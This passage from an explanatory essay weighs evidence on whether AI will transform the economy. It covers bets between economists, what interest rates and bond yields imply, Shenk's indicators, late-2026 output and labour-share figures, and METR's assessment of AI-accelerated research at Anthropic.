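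| Barnett against Caplan | World output is 30% above its earlier yearly peak | $500 against $2,000, in the S&P 500 | 20% | Start of 2043 |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% | End of 2044 |

Caplan's account of the Barnett bet shows why the exact terms matter. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to get building permits. But Barnett wins if output grows by 30%, and an argument that it can't double doesn't rule that out.

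The bet with Karnofsky comes closest to a wager on whether AI is a big deal. Karnofsky expects something extreme but is undecided about whether it will be good or bad, and he wins if it is either. The upper condition is less extreme than it sounds, since output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew by 7.2% a year. Caplan dismisses his own first description of their disagreement as "vague poetry", and the two then had to decide what counts as output. Caplan has agreed to count things that AI systems build in outer space, even if no human buys or uses them.

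Even a well-worded bet may not settle the argument behind it. Erik Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. It averaged 1.1% in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported that Brynjolfsson was ahead in early 2025, after productivity grew 2.7% in 2024. The 14 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance of winning.

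The bet is about how fast productivity grows, whatever the cause, so Gordon could lose it and still be right that AI will not transform productivity as electricity did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) find that AI's effect on productivity seems small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Brynjolfsson's colleague Daniel Rock also thinks generative AI is too new to show up in the figures, though he credits the machine learning of the 2010s.

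### When money is the wrong prize

Some sincere disagreements are hard to bet on because the outcome changes what money is worth. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect if they are right, and someone who expects AI to make everyone rich may not care about winning a few thousand dollars in that world.

Suppose Ruth can win *k* dollars for every dollar she stakes, and a dollar is worth *m* times as much to her if she wins as it is if she loses. The bet is worth taking only if her probability of winning is above

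1 / (1 + *km*)

At odds of four to one, with *m* = 1, Ruth breaks even if the probability of explosive growth is 20%. If explosive growth made her so rich that a dollar mattered only a quarter as much, *m* would be 1/4 and the break-even probability would be 50%. She could then think explosive growth was twice as likely as the odds imply and still refuse the bet. If *m* were zero, she would refuse at any odds. Her refusal therefore wouldn't show that she was insincere.

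The bettors have tried to keep their stakes meaningful even if AI makes people much richer. Caplan and Barnett set theirs in shares because, if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be a trivial sum in 2043. Moll and MacAskill adjust theirs for inflation, which preserves what the money can buy, but a much richer person would still need it less. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so the prize's value doesn't depend on MacAskill's own need for money.

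Another solution is for the doubter to pay first and be repaid with interest if the world carries on as usual. This is a loan, and the market for loans is already enormous.

### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer later would rather spend some of that wealth now, so more of them want to borrow and fewer want to save. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers have to offer lenders more. A standard formula adds up the pressures:

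real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *θg* + *h*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and *g* at 2%, the rate is about 3%. If everyone were sure of 20% growth, it would be about 21%.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

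The inference is weaker if lenders think transformative AI is possible but far from certain. Suppose there is some chance that growth will jump from 2% to 20% after 15 years. Lenders gain little from being repaid in the world where they are rich, so the price they accept depends mostly on the world where they aren't. With the same values of *ρ* and *θ*, the formula's underlying model gives these rises in the 30-year rate:

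| Chance that the event happens within 30 years | Rise if the event is a jump to 20% growth after 15 years | Rise if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 6.1 points | 8.2 points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that lenders don't consider a transformation nearly certain, but poor evidence against a 20% chance, because many other things can move a 30-year rate by 0.7 points. MacAskill could take Moll's bet and also think that bonds are priced about right.

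Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only brings more of what people already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them. If it brings a drug that adds decades of healthy life, people may save more to afford it. Anyone who expects to lose their job to AI also has a reason to save, which pushes rates down. Some people who fear a catastrophe may plan as if they will survive, since their plans matter only if they do.

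In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen. The new models may have disappointed investors, or investors may respond to AI in ways the formula leaves out.

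A rise in interest rates would be ambiguous too. Furman (2026) explains in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres and the rise in share prices have increased demand in an economy already at full employment, which pushes rates up. This upward pressure would exist even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

Investment in AI seems to suggest a larger effect than bond prices do. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), the largest technology companies' $1 trillion bet on AI may pay off only if productivity nearly triples. But a company might invest heavily for a modest chance of an enormous profit, or because it fears what its rivals will do, so its spending doesn't reveal a forecast either.

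### Shenk's indicators

One can look for the causes of explosive growth before the growth itself appears. Shenk, who wrote the May 2026 AI Frontiers article on the "quadrillion-dollar disagreement", proposed three indicators: wage gaps between occupations, depth of adoption, and research productivity.

If Acemoglu is right that AI can do only easy tasks, Shenk expects copywriters' wages to fall while those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople hold up. If AI is also learning the hard tasks, wage gaps should shrink across occupations, faster than people could retrain. But a shrinking gap could support either side, because where workers doing easy tasks earn more than those doing hard ones, the gap also shrinks if only the wages for easy tasks fall.

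Adoption is more useful, provided one looks at how it is changing in regulated fields such as health care. If use there accelerates, the institutional barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise are weaker than they think. A plateau would be less informative, because *AI 2027* predicts that the crucial adopters will be AI companies, which is consistent with slow adoption in hospitals.

Research productivity should be the best evidence of which camp is right, because it bears on whether AI brings a one-time gain or lasting acceleration. Shenk suggests watching patents per research dollar, the time from starting research to filing a patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. He thinks the most important threshold is the point at which research output begins to grow with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers.

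In May, Shenk judged that the sceptics were "winning on points". In most sectors, fewer than 10% of firms had put AI to use, wage gaps weren't shrinking, and scientific productivity showed no upturn. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, found adoption growing rapidly but most firms using AI lightly or not at all.

Research has since moved the furthest. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. That looks like computing power producing research, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished human work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Shenk's threshold now seems close in mathematics. For the wider economy, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find only "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is improving the process of invention, and clinical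 trials will take years to show such an improvement.

### The economy in late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised official estimate reported by Axios. The first estimate was 3.4%, so the revision is three times the gap between Ruth's and Omar's forecasts for 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income. The International Business Times said this put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

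Someone who expects gradual change can accept all of this. Building a railway raises GDP before any train runs, and much of AI's contribution so far has likewise come from building. Furman estimates that the data centres have raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. He says there are signs of higher productivity, but they are hard to see.

Other estimates are much larger. EconoTimes cites a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth over the four quarters to September. Furman's figure is smaller largely because he subtracts imported equipment and allows for higher interest rates that discourage other investment, such as housing. The larger figure describes how much companies spent, while Furman's is an estimate of how much smaller the economy would be if they hadn't, so people who quote the two against each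 other may not disagree.

Someone who expects a rapid transformation can accept the figures just as easily, because ordinary growth statistics are weak evidence of how close AI companies are to automating their own research. So a quarter like this one does little to decide between the camps.

The fall in labour's share of income to 49.6% looks more dramatic, partly because that figure is close to the 45% that labour's share reaches by 2030 in the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The two figures aren't comparable, because the scenario starts from 60% in 2026 and so must use a broader measure than employees' pay as a share of national income. The official share has fallen only slightly below its previous range, and rising profits could explain that without AI replacing many workers.

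Unemployment would separate their scenarios more clearly, because the difference is larger than any plausible revision to the figures. In the extreme scenario, nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are out of work by 2030, while in the modest one AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point.

Forecasts for next year are easier to check but less informative. On 30 September, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026) reported that Musk expected growth in 2027 to be more than 50% higher than in 2026, "so >3.3%". The 3.3% figure assumes growth of 2.2% for all of 2026, but 2.2% was the rate for a single quarter. If growth in 2026 is 3%, growth in 2027 will have to exceed 4.5% to meet the 50% forecast, but only 3.3% to meet the other. Growth at either threshold would not refute Moll, whose baseline is 4% to 5%.

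### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor have said their thesis is most vulnerable on this point, since they think it is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

The best evidence comes from the evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

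This is substantial evidence that the loop has begun in a weak form. It fits badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's statement in September 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. It doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because a single doubling of speed is also consistent with progress that stays at the new pace. Ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years at a steady double speed, but just over two if the speed kept doubling every year. Repeating METR's assessment every few months would help distinguish these cases.

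The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, whereas Narayanan argues that the essential human work is hard to specify. He makes an exception for a closed loop with too little human oversight, but faster progress doesn't show that people are no longer involved. Outsiders also can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

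In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Two people could therefore agree on everything METR measured and still disagree about whether the threshold has been "met", if one of them counts only what has already happened.

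### Predictions without dates

Narayanan and Kapoor might say that much of this testing favours the other side's way of thinking. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they reject a sudden take-off and so see no need to imagine a world further ahead than the one they describe. They think a detailed scenario for 2035 makes sense mainly to people who already believe that the technology's own logic will determine what happens. In their view, society's response matters at least as much and is much harder to predict. For example, many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say hasn't happened, while AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers.

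This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about the future, but a much weaker reason to avoid giving dates. Moll and Imas refuse to argue about the economy of 2080 or 2100 and don't describe life in 2033, but they do say growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Someone can rule out one outcome without knowing which of the remaining outcomes will occur, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

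Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI by the end of 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions for 2027 come true and Kokotajlo's doesn't, that will be evidence for slower progress, even though Erdil never described the world of 2040.

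Narayanan and Kapoor could also attach dates or triggers to their claim that AI's effects will take decades, and still keep their objection. Sarma and colleagues suggest naming triggers in advance, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, that would force people with long timelines to think again. Until Narayanan and Kapoor add dates or triggers, a slow year is only weak evidence for their claim, because they haven't said what would count as a fast one.
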